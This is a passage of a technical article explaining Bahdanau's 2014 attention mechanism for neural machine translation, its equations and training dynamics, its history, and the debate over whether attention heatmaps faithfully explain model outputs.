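# Bahdanau attention and context vectors as explanations of sequence models

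## Translation models, word alignment and what counts as an explanation

Attention is a component of neural networks that gives each part of an input a weight every time the network produces a part of its output. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, added it to a system that translated English into French. For each French word, the model computed a weight between 0 and 1 for every English word, with the weights summing to 1. It then used the weighted average of its vectors for the English words, called the context vector, to help predict the French word. Translation improved, and as a by-product the weights formed a grid that could be printed as a heatmap, with English words along one side, French words along the other, and a bright square wherever a weight was high.

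Such a picture looks like an explanation. A bright square where *Area* meets *zone* suggests that the model wrote *zone* because of *Area*. Researchers have disputed that inference for years, and the dispute extends well beyond translation because the Transformer relies on attention throughout. *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (Li, 2022) describes the Transformer as the dominant architecture in language processing. The dispute is easier to follow with some knowledge of the translation systems that preceded attention, because only one of the two families accounted for where its output words came from.

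### The encoder-decoder and its single vector

A neural translator assigns a probability to every possible translation of a sentence, and does so one word at a time. For a source sentence x and a translation y₁, y₂, …, y_T,

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(y_T | y₁, …, y_T₋₁, x).

At each step, the model's only task is to estimate how likely each word in the vocabulary is to come next, given the source sentence and the words produced so far. A search procedure uses these estimates to look for a sequence with a high total probability. The usual choice, beam search, keeps only a handful of the best partial translations at each step.

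The early systems did this with two recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network processes a sequence item by item and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next: hₜ = f(xₜ, hₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the current word in numerical form and f is a function with learned parameters. The encoder network processes the source sentence. The decoder network starts from what the encoder passes to it, produces a word, takes that word as its next input, and repeats this until it produces an end-of-sentence marker. Training adjusts both networks together to make the correct translations in a large collection of sentence pairs more probable, without labels showing which source words correspond to which words of the translation.

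The encoder passed the decoder a single vector of fixed length. *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014) introduced a design in which the encoder's hidden state after the last symbol summarizes the whole input. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, scaled this up with four layers of LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that help it retain information over many steps. Their model represented every sentence with 8,000 numbers, whether it had three words or sixty. Bahdanau and colleagues conjectured that the fixed length was a bottleneck, because the encoder has to fit more information into the same space when a sentence is longer.

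There was decent evidence for the conjecture, but it had another possible explanation. *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation* (Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues, 2014) reported that translation quality fell steeply as sentences grew longer, as measured by BLEU, a score for overlap with a human reference translation (higher is better). The recurrent model scored 13.92 on the full English-French test set, against 33.30 for a conventional system. On sentences of 10 to 20 words, the gap narrowed to 20.99 against 32.00. One long test sentence was about the difficulty of reconciling access to licensed marijuana with a ban on cannabis businesses near schools. The model's French translation was about balancing the rights of the child within the limits of a blood-collection company. Cho and colleagues thought the most likely reason was that the vector lacked the capacity to encode a long,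 complicated sentence. But they had also trained the model only on sentences of at most 30 words, which would hurt its performance on longer ones whatever the size of the vector.

Sutskever and colleagues, with a bigger vector and longer training sentences, reported no trouble with long sentences. They attributed this to feeding in the source words in reverse order, which raised BLEU from 25.9 to 30.6. Reversal puts the first source words next to the first words of the translation, which they believed made the connection easier to learn in training. The tutorial *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017) points out that reversal assumes similar word order in the two languages, which is a fair assumption for English and French but a poor one for many other pairs. These models are now obsolete, and the rest of this account does not depend on exactly how much the bottleneck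 limited them.

The single vector also makes translations hard to explain, even for short sentences. Every output word depends on the same list of numbers, and no part of that list corresponds to a particular source word. When the model of Cho and colleagues produced *sang* (blood), no part of its architecture showed which English word was responsible.

### Word alignment

The older systems did have such a place. A word alignment is a set of links between the words of a sentence and the words of its translation. Koehn's lecture slides *Machine Translation* (2018) use the German *das Haus ist klein* and the English *the house is small*. With the words in each sentence numbered from 1 to 4, the alignment is 1–1, 2–2, 3–3, 4–4. If the German is reordered to *klein ist das Haus*, the links cross, with *the* linked to position 3, *house* to 4, *is* to 2 and *small* to 1.

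Words in real sentence pairs do not always match one to one. German *übermorgen* corresponds to four English words, "the day after tomorrow", and some words have no counterpart at all. Alignment programs link these to an artificial empty word. Under Li's general definition, an alignment can be any set of pairs of positions, so one word may have several links or none. However, any two words are either aligned or not, with no degrees in between.

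Programs can learn word alignments without hand-labeled links. GIZA++, the standard tool for many years, needs only a large collection of translated sentences and treats the alignment as a hidden variable. In the simplest of its underlying models, all alignments start equally probable. The program estimates which words tend to translate which, uses those estimates to update the probability of each alignment, and repeats. If *Haus* often appears in sentences whose translations contain *house*, the program raises the probability of linking the two words and lowers the probability of other links.

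### Alignment as explanation in phrase-based translation

Phrase-based translation, the leading method before neural networks, relies on these links. In *Statistical Phrase-Based Translation*, Koehn, Och and Marcu (2003) describe a system that cuts the source sentence into phrases, translates each one, and may then reorder them. A "phrase" here is any run of words, whether or not it is a grammatical unit. For example, German *es gibt* literally means "it gives" but translates as "there is". Neither phrase is a grammatical unit, but the pair is very useful. To collect such pairs, Koehn and colleagues aligned a parallel corpus word by word and kept every pair of phrases whose words were linked only to each other. They estimated the probability of each phrase translation from its relative frequency.

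At translation time the system can print what it did. The manual of Moses, an open-source phrase-based translator, works through *das ist ein kleines haus*, which comes out as "this is a small house" with the following record:

| English phrase | German words it came from |
|---|---|
| this is | das ist |
| a | ein |
| small | kleines |
| house | haus |

The alignment records the computation itself. The program produced "small" by looking up *kleines* in a table, and without *kleines* that entry would not have been available. *Neural Machine Translation* (Stahlberg, 2019) treats the alignment as an explanation of the translation, since each target phrase comes from one source phrase. *An Operation Sequence Model for Explainable Neural Machine Translation* (Stahlberg, Saunders and Byrne, 2018) goes a little further and calls the older process "transparent" because alignment identifies the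 source word that *caused* a target word. People later measured attention against this standard, often without saying so.

It is a high standard in one respect and a modest one in another. The record settles where an English phrase came from. It does not settle why the system chose that phrase over the alternatives, because the choice depends on a product of several scores:

p(e | f) = φ(f | e)^w₁ × LM(e)^w₂ × D(e, f)^w₃ × W(e)^w₄

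Here f is the foreign sentence and e the English one; φ comes from the phrase table, LM is a language model that scores the fluency of the English without reference to the German, D penalises reordering, W adjusts for length, and the exponents are adjustable weights. In the example the total log-probability is −28.923, of which the language model accounts for −27.091 and the phrase table for only −1.833. The search settings also affect the output. If Moses can consider only one translation per phrase, it produces "it is a small house"; if it can keep only one partial translation at each stage, it produces "this is a little house". The links back to the German would be the same in all these cases, so they cannot explain the choice of "small" over "little". Even in the best case, then, alignment is a partial explanation. It shows exactly which German words each English phrase came from, but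 leaves out much else that determines the translation, including the language model and the search settings.

Neural translation models, unlike phrase-based ones, do not record which source words produced each part of the output. In *Neural Machine Translation with Explicit Phrase Alignment*, Zhang, Luan and colleagues (2019) write that this makes the translation process hard to interpret and makes it hard to force particular words or structures into the output. They gave the neural model a search space like that of a phrase-based system. Stahlberg and colleagues had earlier trained a model to write out a sequence of operations instead of a plain translation. Some operations insert a target word and others advance a marker through the source sentence, so each inserted word is linked to the source word at the marker. Translation quality stayed similar, with BLEU rising from 37.5 to 38.4 on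 Portuguese-English and falling from 37.6 to 37.1 on Spanish-English. In one example, the model wrote "abroad" instead of "body shape", and the links showed which Portuguese word it had mistranslated.

That is useful for finding errors, but the guarantee is weaker than it was in Moses. The network that emits the operations has access to the whole source sentence at every step, so other source words can influence the word it inserts. The model has learned to output the link alongside the translation.

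### Correspondence, cause and persuasion

A heatmap of attention weights raises three questions that are easy to confuse: whether the bright squares mark words that translate each other, whether they mark the words that led the model to its output, and whether they convince the person looking at them.

The source words that correspond to a translated word may not be the only ones that caused it. Bahdanau and colleagues discuss *the man*, which their model translated as *l'homme*. An ordinary word alignment links *the* to *l'* and *man* to *homme*. But English *the* can become *le*, *la*, *les* or *l'*, depending on the noun that follows, so *man* must be among the causes of *l'* if the model produced the right article for the right reason. A heatmap that matched the alignment exactly would omit this cause, while one that put some weight on *man* would match less well but might well be a better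 guide to the computation. Agreement with human-made alignments is therefore evidence about correspondence, and only indirectly, if at all, about cause.

An attention plot can be persuasive without explaining the model. A reader who knows English and French expects *Area* to align with *zone*, so a bright square there is satisfying. That satisfaction comes from the reader's knowledge of the two languages, which doesn't depend on what the model did internally.

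This last contrast is usually described as one between *faithful* explanations, which correctly report what led the model to its output, and *plausible* ones, which convince people whether or not they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on distinguishing the two and give an example of explanations that can be plausible without being faithful. A second component is trained to justify a classifier's decisions by imitating justifications that humans wrote. Its justifications may read well, but nothing guarantees that they reflect how the classifier decided. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since people will act on it. In a companion paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they add that an explanation can be plausible regardless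 of whether the model was correct, and they regard deliberately pursuing plausibility as an ethical issue.

Plausibility and faithfulness may still be related in practice. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) examined both in explanations that large language models write for their own answers. Across the models tested on two datasets, those with more plausible explanations also tended to score higher on a measure of faithfulness, though the paper notes that the sample was small. Even if this tendency holds, it would be little help in deciding whether to believe a particular explanation.

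Whether faithfulness or plausibility matters depends on who the explanation is for. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, observe that most studies of attention as explanation assume a model developer as the user, usually without saying so. A developer who wants to find and fix faults needs faithfulness but not plausibility, since the model may work in ways no human would find natural. They also point out that the debate uses a narrow notion of explanation. In most of these papers, explaining a prediction means identifying which input words mattered most to it.

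Saliency methods address that narrow question by estimating how strongly each input affects an output. Gradient methods compute how much the output would change if the numbers representing an input word changed very slightly. Occlusion methods remove or alter a word, run the model again, and record how much the probability of the original output changes. Both cover the whole computation from input to output, whereas an attention weight belongs to one step in the middle. Neither method is infallible. Bastings and Filippova caution that a sentence with a word removed may be unlike anything the model met in training. A drop in probability may then reflect the oddity of the sentence more than the importance of the missing word.

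## How a context vector is formed from annotations

The 2014 model computes a new context vector for every word it produces. The equations below are from Bahdanau and colleagues, who left out the bias terms for readability.

### Annotations

The encoder is a pair of recurrent networks. One processes the source sentence from the first word to the last, the other from the last word to the first, and each has a hidden state of 1,000 numbers. They share the table that converts words into vectors (620 numbers per word), but their other parameters are separate. For source word j, the model joins the two hidden states end to end:

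h_j = [forward state at word j ; backward state at word j]

The annotation of word j is a vector of 2,000 numbers. The encoder keeps one for every word, so the decoder can draw on 20,000 numbers for a 10-word sentence and 100,000 for a 50-word sentence.

The forward half of h_j depends on words 1 to j, and the backward half on word j to the last word, so every annotation depends on the whole sentence. Bahdanau and colleagues expected each annotation to concentrate on the words near j, because recurrent networks tend to represent recent inputs better than distant ones, but the equations don't guarantee this. In *the man*, for instance, the backward network processes *man* just before *the*, so the annotation of *the* can carry information about *man*.

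### Scores, weights and the weighted sum

Before output word i, the scoring network computes one number for each source position j:

e_ij = v_aᵀ tanh(W_a s_(i−1) + U_a h_j)

Here s_(i−1) is the decoder's hidden state from the previous step. The matrices W_a and U_a turn the state and the annotation into vectors of 1,000 numbers each. The function tanh maps each entry of their sum to a value between −1 and 1, and the 1,000 coefficients in v_a weight these values, which are then added to give a single score. These parameters, about three million in total, are the same for every position and every step. This kind of scoring is usually called additive attention, after the sum inside the tanh.

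The attention mechanism would not work without the tanh. Removing it would split the score into one term for the decoder state and another for the annotation. The decoder term would be the same for every source position, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the output of the softmax that follows. The weights would therefore be the same for every output word.

The softmax function converts the scores into attention weights:

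α_ij = exp(e_ij) / [exp(e_i1) + exp(e_i2) + … + exp(e_iT)]

where T is the number of source words. Only differences between scores matter: a position that scores one point higher than another gets about 2.72 times its weight. No finite score produces a weight of exactly zero, so every annotation makes some contribution, however small, to every context vector. The context vector itself is the weighted sum:

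c_i = α_i1 h_1 + α_i2 h_2 + … + α_iT h_T

A toy example with three source words and annotations of two numbers instead of 2,000 shows the arithmetic. The scores are made up.

| Source position | Annotation | Score for output word 1 | Weight | Score for output word 2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.665 | 0 | 0.090 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.245 | 2 | 0.665 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 0 | 0.090 | 1 | 0.245 |
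| Context vector | | | (0.755, 0.335) | | (0.335, 0.910) |

For the first word, exp(2), exp(1) and exp(0) are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107. Dividing each by that total gives the weights. The context vector is 0.665 × (1, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 1) + 0.090 × (1, 1), or about (0.755, 0.335). The annotations stay the same for the second word, but the decoder's state changes, which changes the scores and therefore the context vector.

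Softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. Litman (2025) proves in *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* that these are the unique weights that maximize the weighted average score plus the entropy of the weights, a measure of how evenly they are spread. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, putting all the weight on the first position gives a total of 2, equal weights give 2.10, and the softmax weights give 2.41, the highest possible. Softmax therefore gives more weight to higher scores but still spreads some across the other positions.

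The scoring network runs once for every pair of a source word and an output word, or 600 times for a 20-word sentence with a 30-word translation. Bahdanau and colleagues reduced the computation by calculating each U_a h_j only once, since it does not depend on the output word.

### Where the context vector enters the decoder

The decoder is a gated recurrent network with three inputs at each step: its previous state, the word before the one it is about to produce, and the context vector. The context vector enters in four places, each with its own matrix of learned parameters (C_r, C_z, C and C_o):

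| Part of the decoder | Formula |
|---|---|
| Reset gate | r_i = σ(C_r c_i + U_r s_(i−1) + W_r E y_(i−1)) |
| Update gate | z_i = σ(C_z c_i + U_z s_(i−1) + W_z E y_(i−1)) |
| Candidate state | s̃_i = tanh(C c_i + U[r_i ∘ s_(i−1)] + W E y_(i−1)) |
| Output layer | t̃_i = C_o c_i + U_o s_(i−1) + V_o E y_(i−1) |

E y_(i−1) is the vector for the previous output word, σ squashes numbers into the range from 0 to 1, and ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The reset gate determines how much of the old state goes into the candidate. The update gate then mixes the old state with the candidate:

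s_i = (1 − z_i) ∘ s_(i−1) + z_i ∘ s̃_i

The output layer produces 1,000 numbers, keeps the larger of each neighboring pair, and uses the remaining 500 to compute a score for every word in the French vocabulary. A second softmax turns those scores into probabilities.

The paper is inconsistent about the order of these operations. In the main text, the probability of word i depends on y_(i−1), s_i and c_i, so the decoder updates its state before it predicts the word. The appendix, which describes the experimental model in more detail, computes the output from s_(i−1), as in the table. Later accounts have followed both versions. Luong, Pham and Manning (2015), in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, describe a decoder that updates first. Sennrich, Firat and colleagues (2017), in *Nematus*, a paper on a translation toolkit, list the phases of the 2014 decoder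 as "Look, Generate, Update" and say they simplified their own decoder by swapping the last two. Cho co-wrote both the 2014 paper and the Nematus paper, so the experiments probably used the appendix version.

The order of the state update and the prediction determines how c_i can influence word i. If the update comes first, all four terms in the table affect that word. If the prediction comes first, the context vector affects word i only through C_o c_i, and the other three terms affect only the words that follow.

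Taken literally, the equations in the 2014 paper put y_(i−1) into s_i but not into s_(i−1), so the model would score the source positions for word i without using the word it had just produced. In the version that Sennrich and colleagues tabulate, the decoder updates its state with each word right after generating it, so the next scores do depend on that word.

Attention isn't the only way for source information to reach the decoder. The decoder's first state comes directly from the encoder:

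s_0 = tanh(W_s × backward state at word 1)

The backward network reaches word 1 last, so its state there summarizes the whole sentence, much like the single vector in the older models. This state affects the first set of scores, and through the recurrence it can affect every later decoder state and output word without passing through any attention weight. Nematus instead starts the decoder from the average of all the annotations, which also bypasses the weights.

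### The older model as a special case

Bahdanau and colleagues note that their model becomes the earlier encoder-decoder if c_i is fixed to the last forward state, the one at the final source word. Every output word then receives the same summary of the source sentence, and the scoring network has no role. An attention model could come very close to this by itself, but only by putting all its weight on the last annotation at every step and ignoring the backward half of that annotation.

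The match is not exact. In *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, the summary vector c is tanh(V h_N), a transformation of the last hidden state h_N, where N is the number of source words. The decoder's initial state is also computed from c, whereas in the newer model s_0 still depends on the backward network even when c_i is fixed. The older decoder also applies its reset gate to the term containing c, and predicts each word from its current state. These differences are small beside the addition of attention, but they mean that comparing the two published models does not quite isolate the effect of attention.

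### The "expected annotation"

Bahdanau and colleagues suggest treating α_ij as the probability that output word i is a translation of source word j. The context vector c_i is then an expected value, which they call an "expected annotation". If we drew source positions at random with these probabilities, the average of their annotations would approach c_i as the number of draws grew. In the example, about two draws in three give (1, 0), and the long-run average is (0.755, 0.335), which no single draw can produce.

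The model never draws a source position from the attention weights. Bahdanau and colleagues say that, unlike older systems, their model does not treat the alignment as a hidden variable. *Latent Alignment and Variational Attention* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2018) explains the difference. A model with a hidden alignment would make a separate prediction for each source position and then average the predictions, whereas attention averages the annotations first and makes one prediction from the result.

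The two procedures can give quite different answers. Suppose a vector whose first number is x gives some output word a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(8 − 10x)). In the toy example, positions 1 and 3 have x = 1 and each give the word a probability of 0.88, while position 2 has x = 0 and gives it a probability of almost zero. Averaging these predictions with the weights for the first output word gives about 0.67. The context vector has x = 0.755, which gives only 0.39.

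The discrepancy disappears when a single position has all the weight, and it is small when the prediction varies almost linearly between the annotations. Deng and colleagues report that the approximation works remarkably well in practice and that the weights often become more concentrated during training. Translation improved when they trained models to average the predictions exactly, but these models had to repeat the output computation for every source position. The probabilistic reading is therefore most accurate for heatmap rows with one very bright square and least accurate for rows that spread the weight over several quite different annotations.

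### How training reaches the scoring network

The scoring network learns which source words to favor without any labels that identify them. Training minimizes a loss L, the negative log-probability of the correct translation. Because every operation between the scores and L is smooth, we can compute how a slight change in any score would change L and adjust the parameters accordingly.

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, work out the resulting formula for a simple Transformer-style attention layer. Their derivation of the score gradient uses only the softmax and the weighted sum, so it carries over to the 2014 model. Let u_i be the gradient of the loss with respect to c_i, meaning a vector that gives the change in loss per unit change in each entry of the context vector. In a recurrent decoder it has to include the effects on later words as well. Because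 c_i is a weighted sum, raising α_ij by a tiny amount changes the loss in proportion to

b_ij = u_i · h_j

But the weights have to sum to 1, so raising one lowers the others. Taking that into account gives the gradient for the score:

∂L/∂e_ij = α_ij (b_ij − b̄_i), where b̄_i = α_i1 b_i1 + … + α_iT b_iT

Training moves each score in the opposite direction from its gradient, so an annotation's score rises if the annotation would reduce the loss more than the current mixture does, and falls if it would do worse. Litman obtains the same gradient and shows that it matches an update rule from reinforcement learning, in which actions that turn out better than average become more probable.

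In the same example, suppose the gradient at the first context vector is (−1, 1), so the loss would fall if the first entry grew and rise if the second did. Then b is −1, 1 and 0 for the three positions, and its weighted average is −0.42. The score gradients are −0.39, 0.35 and 0.04. A gradient descent step of size 1 would change the scores from (2, 1, 0) to about (2.39, 0.65, −0.04), and the weights from (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) to about (0.79, 0.14, 0.07). Position 3 loses weight even though its b is zero, because zero is above the weighted average.

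The formula has no term for word alignment. Source words that translate the output word gain weight only to the extent that their annotations help predict that word, and any other annotation that helped as much would gain weight in the same way. Because α_ij is a factor in the formula, a position with very little weight gets only a very small correction, even if its annotation would be useful.

In practice, the model cannot adjust each score separately. The corrections go to v_a, W_a and U_a, which all sentences share, and further back to the decoder states and the annotations. The annotations also receive a direct correction through the weighted sum, in proportion to their weights. Agarwal and colleagues point out that this creates a feedback loop. A position with a high weight gets an annotation better suited to the output words that use it, which tends to raise its weight further. The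 scoring network and the encoder therefore do not learn independently.

Every word has the same weight at the start of training because Bahdanau and colleagues initialize v_a to zero. This makes every score zero, so each word of a 20-word sentence gets a weight of 0.05. Of v_a, W_a and U_a, only v_a can change on the first update, because the gradients for the other two are multiplied by v_a.

In *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns*, Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021) studied how attention weights develop during training in recurrent translation models whose scoring function differs slightly from Bahdanau's. They argue that learning has roughly two stages. While the weights are still nearly uniform, the model learns which source words tend to occur with which output words. Once it has learned some of these associations, putting more weight on the source word that predicts the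 output reduces the loss, so the weights start to change. At the start of training, a simplified version of their model learns from the same table of co-occurrence counts as IBM Model 1, a classical word-alignment method.

To test this, Snell and colleagues trained a model with its attention weights fixed at uniform values. For each output word, they measured how probable the correct word would be if the model used only the encoder state at one source position, and repeated this for every position. On a German-English dataset, the position with the most weight in a normally trained model was among the top 5% by this measure 36% of the time, compared with 7% by chance. The figure was 55% when they took the measure from the normally trained model. A model can evidently learn some word translation without learned attention, but this leaves much of the final attention pattern unexplained.

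In their second experiment, Snell and colleagues removed the useful co-occurrences. The model had to copy its input, but every input was a reordering of the same 40 words, so each input word occurred with each output word equally often. Some training runs failed to learn the task. When each input contained 40 words drawn from a set of 60, all runs succeeded. The same architecture can express the solution in both cases, so the failures came from the learning process. Snell and colleagues caution that their account assumes that information about a word mostly stays in the encoder state at its own position and that the weights can vary freely, neither of which is strictly true.

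### Luong's variant and the Transformer

Luong and colleagues later changed how the weights are computed, as did *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the Transformer's cross-attention. In the table, s is the decoder's vector and h_j is the encoder's vector at position j.

| | Bahdanau and colleagues | Luong and colleagues | Transformer cross-attention |
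|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder vector in the score | Previous state | Current state | Vector from the previous decoder layer |
| Score | v_aᵀ tanh(W_a s + U_a h_j) | s · h_j, or s · W_a h_j, among others | (W_Q s) · (W_K h_j) / √d |
| What the weights multiply | h_j | h_j | W_V h_j |
| Sets of weights per output word | 1 | 1 | 48 in the original base model |

Luong's decoder updates its state before scoring the encoder's vectors. It then combines the context vector with the new state to predict the word. In the basic version, the context vector is not an input to later state updates. Luong and colleagues therefore added "input feeding", which passes the combined vector to the next step so that the model has information about its earlier attention weights. Bahdanau's 2014 decoder already has a similar connection, since c_i is part of the state update.

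Luong and colleagues also tested a version of additive scoring, which predicted words less well than a plain dot product. This was not a fair trial of the 2014 formula, because they had simplified it by fixing the part of the matrix that applies to the encoder's vectors. It matters for heatmaps of their dot-product models that, when extracting alignments, they assigned the weights computed at step i to word i−1, the word the decoder had just received as input, and not to the word it was about to predict.

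The Transformer replaces the scoring network with a dot product between two learned projections, the query W_Q s and the key W_K h_j. According to *Machine Learning* (2025), computing the weights then requires no sequential processing. In the 2014 model, the scores for one word cannot be computed until the decoder state from the previous word is available. The Transformer's weights also multiply a third projection, the value W_V h_j, instead of the annotations themselves.

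Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in each query and key vector, keeps the scores from getting too large. If the entries of both vectors are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has a standard deviation of √d, which is 8 for the original model's 64-entry vectors. Without the division, two scores would often differ by 8 points, which would give one position about 3,000 times the weight of the other. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores this large make the gradients extremely small. The formula for the score gradient supports this. When one position has nearly all the weight, its b is almost equal to b̄_i and the other weights are close to zero, so every gradient is close to zero.

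A Transformer decoder repeats this computation many times. The original base model has six decoder layers, each with eight cross-attention heads that have their own projections and compute their own weights. Each layer concatenates the eight weighted sums, applies another learned matrix, and passes the result on. That result is the nearest equivalent of a 2014 context vector, and each of the six layers computes its own.

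## Why attention was introduced and how it came to be read as explanation

Bahdanau and colleagues introduced attention to improve translation, especially of long sentences. Their paper presents the fixed-length vector as the problem and learned alignment as the solution. Its stated aims do not include explaining the model's output to people. They did inspect the attention weights once the model worked, and later papers treated such inspections as much more important.

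### The translation test

In their main experiment, Bahdanau and colleagues compared English-French models with and without attention, trained on the same 348 million words. They trained each design twice, once on sentences of up to 30 words and once on sentences of up to 50, for about five days each. They kept only the 30,000 most frequent words in each language and replaced all others with a single "unknown" marker. The table gives BLEU scores for the full test set of 3,003 sentences and for the sentences with no unknown words in either the source or the reference translation.

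| System | All sentences | No unknown words |
|---|---|---|
| Without attention, up to 30 words | 13.93 | 24.19 |
| With attention, up to 30 words | 21.50 | 31.44 |
| Without attention, up to 50 words | 17.82 | 26.71 |
| With attention, up to 50 words | 26.75 | 34.16 |
| With attention, up to 50 words, longer training | 28.45 | 36.15 |
| Moses (phrase-based) | 33.30 | 35.63 |

These scores are dated, but they help separate the effect of the single vector from that of short training sentences, which the earlier results of Cho and colleagues could not do. Raising the limit on training sentences from 30 to 50 words added 3.9 points to the score of the model without attention. Adding attention while keeping the limit at 30 added 7.6 points, nearly twice as much.

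Without attention, translation quality dropped sharply as sentences grew longer. The attention model trained on sentences of up to 50 words showed no decline, even on sentences of 50 words or more. One test sentence ended with Disney's plan to build relationships with audiences "via digital platforms that are becoming ever more important". The model without attention went wrong after about 30 words, wrote about digital *readers* who were becoming more *complex*, and never closed the quotation marks. The attention model translated the whole sentence correctly.

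Some of the gain may have come from the attention model's additional backward encoder. Extra training doesn't explain the gain, because the two 50-word models trained for about the same number of hours and the attention model made fewer than half as many parameter updates. The comparison is still good evidence that the mechanism did what its designers wanted.

### From cursors to a soft search

Bahdanau later described how the idea came about in an email that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in December 2024. According to Turing Post's *What Is the Attention Mechanism?*, which quotes part of the email and summarizes the rest, the first plan was to have two "cursors", one moving through the source sentence and one through the translation. The plan was inspired by the RNN transducer, Alex Graves's earlier design for pairs of sequences with different lengths, but it was too complicated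 to build during an internship. Bahdanau then tried moving the cursors in step, which amounted to a fixed diagonal alignment and worked but was inelegant.

Bahdanau then thought that the decoder could learn where to put the cursor in the source sentence. He traced this idea to translation exercises in middle-school English lessons, in which students look back and forth between the two texts. He made it trainable with a softmax and a weighted average of the encoder states, and it worked on the first attempt.

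Cho's recollections fit this account. In an interview for the Super Data Science Podcast, *Attention, World Models and the Future of AI, with Prof. Kyunghyun Cho* (2026), Cho said that Bahdanau sketched the idea on paper one morning and that the group could see it working three or four days later. A Google team was training a similar translator on eight graphics processors, while the Montreal group used one. A university lab could not realistically get more data or computing power, so the group needed a better algorithm.

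Graves had already built a soft alignment for a different task. The handwriting model in *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013) receives a text and produces a sequence of pen positions, about 25 for each letter. The model has to keep track of which letter it is writing, and Graves had tried the RNN transducer for this with discouraging results. The replacement was a "soft window" over the text. At pen step t, character number u gets the weight

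φ(t, u) = a₁ exp(−b₁(κ₁ − u)²) + … + a_K exp(−b_K(κ_K − u)²)

Each term is a bell-shaped bump whose height (a), narrowness (b) and center (κ) the network sets at every step. The network adds a positive number to the old center to get the new one, so the bumps can only move forward through the text. That suits handwriting, but Bahdanau and colleagues considered it a severe limitation for translation, because languages order their words differently. Scoring every source position takes more computation, but it allows the largest weight to jump in either direction.

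Graves also printed the weights as a heatmap, a year before the translation paper, and suggested loosely interpreting each weight as "the network's belief" that it was writing that character. Labeling this heatmap with characters was better justified than labeling the later translation heatmaps with words. The window weights multiply character codes, which contain no information about neighboring letters, while the 2014 attention weights multiply annotations that depend on the entire sentence.

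Bengio gave Turing Post a separate account of the motive, comparing a model with a single vector to a translator who reads a whole French book and then writes the English version from memory. Attention let the model look back at any detail while producing each word. He also explained that the weights are graded because picking a single location would have been incompatible with ordinary gradient-based training. The model instead got a "budget" of attention that it could split across locations. The shades of gray in a heatmap therefore come from a requirement of the training method, not from a decision to show people how much each word mattered.

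Bahdanau called the architecture RNNsearch and remembered Bengio adding the word "attention" to the paper's conclusion in one of the last revisions, but Turing Post found it on the fourth page, three times in one passage. Their accounts of influences also differ. Bengio said the group knew of earlier work on attention in computer vision, while Bahdanau said the idea arose independently of the older cognitive science papers. Such discrepancies are unsurprising in recollections of events from a decade or more before. The recollections and the paper agree that the group wanted to build a better translator.

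### What the 2014 paper said about its weights

The paper comes closest to making an explanatory claim in the passage that introduces the word "attention". It states that a weight, or the score behind it, "reflects the importance of the annotation" in deciding the decoder's next state and generating the next word. This is a causal claim about annotations, not source words.

Bahdanau and colleagues did not test whether a higher attention weight marks a more important annotation. They could, for example, have removed the annotation with the highest weight and checked whether the prediction changed more than when they removed another one. Their BLEU comparison measures the effect of the whole attention mechanism, so it does not show whether an annotation with a weight of 0.6 matters more than one with a weight of 0.2.

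"Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate" presents four heatmaps of attention weights. Bahdanau et al. chose one sentence themselves and drew the other three at random from test sentences of 10 to 20 words without unknown words. Random selection is better than choosing the best-looking heatmaps, but the length limit excluded the long sentences that had motivated the design.

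Bahdanau and colleagues focused on two phrases. The French translation of *European Economic Area* is *zone économique européenne*, which reverses the word order. The largest attention weights linked *zone* to *Area* and then moved back through the English phrase one word at a time, which Graves's forward-only window could not have done. When *the man* became *l'homme*, the weights for *l'* covered both English words, and Bahdanau and colleagues presented this as an advantage over ordinary word alignment.

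The linguistic reasoning is sound in both cases. But the first heatmap was treated as evidence for the model because it matched the word alignment, and the second because it departed from it. Without a prediction made in advance, a reader who knows both languages can find a good reason for many different patterns. The abstract accurately reports that the alignments "agree well with our intuition". This agreement is evidence of plausibility, but the paper has no comparable evidence that the weights are faithful.

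### Attention maps become a selling point

The Montreal lab soon had a more attractive way to look at the weights. Cho told the Super Data Science Podcast that Bart van Merriënboer, then an intern, built a web page where visitors could type a sentence, usually in French, and see its English translation and a picture of how attention connected the words. Cho found the page beautiful and said such demonstrations give researchers more intuition about how their algorithms work.

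Within a few months of the translation paper, *Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015), a paper on image captions that Cho and Bengio co-wrote, listed the ability to visualize attention among its main contributions. The encoder turned a picture into 196 vectors, one for each square of a 14-by-14 grid, and the decoder reweighted them for each word of the caption. Xu and colleagues enlarged the grid of weights, blurred it and laid it over the picture, so that a bright patch might cover a frisbee as the model produced the word *frisbee*. They wrote that this added an "extra layer of interpretability".

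"Show, Attend and Tell" also claimed that attention maps could give an intuition about why the model had made a mistake. One incorrect caption was "A woman holding a clock in her hand". A bright patch on some round object would suggest that the model had mistaken that object for a clock. This hypothesis is reasonable, and one could test it by covering the object and running the model again. The paper shows the pictures but doesn't test the hypothesis, and its numerical results measure the quality of the captions.

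Several details of the captioning model make its maps harder to interpret than they look:

- Each of the 196 vectors depends on an area of the picture that overlaps heavily with its neighbors' areas, so the edge of a bright patch isn't the edge of what influenced the vector.
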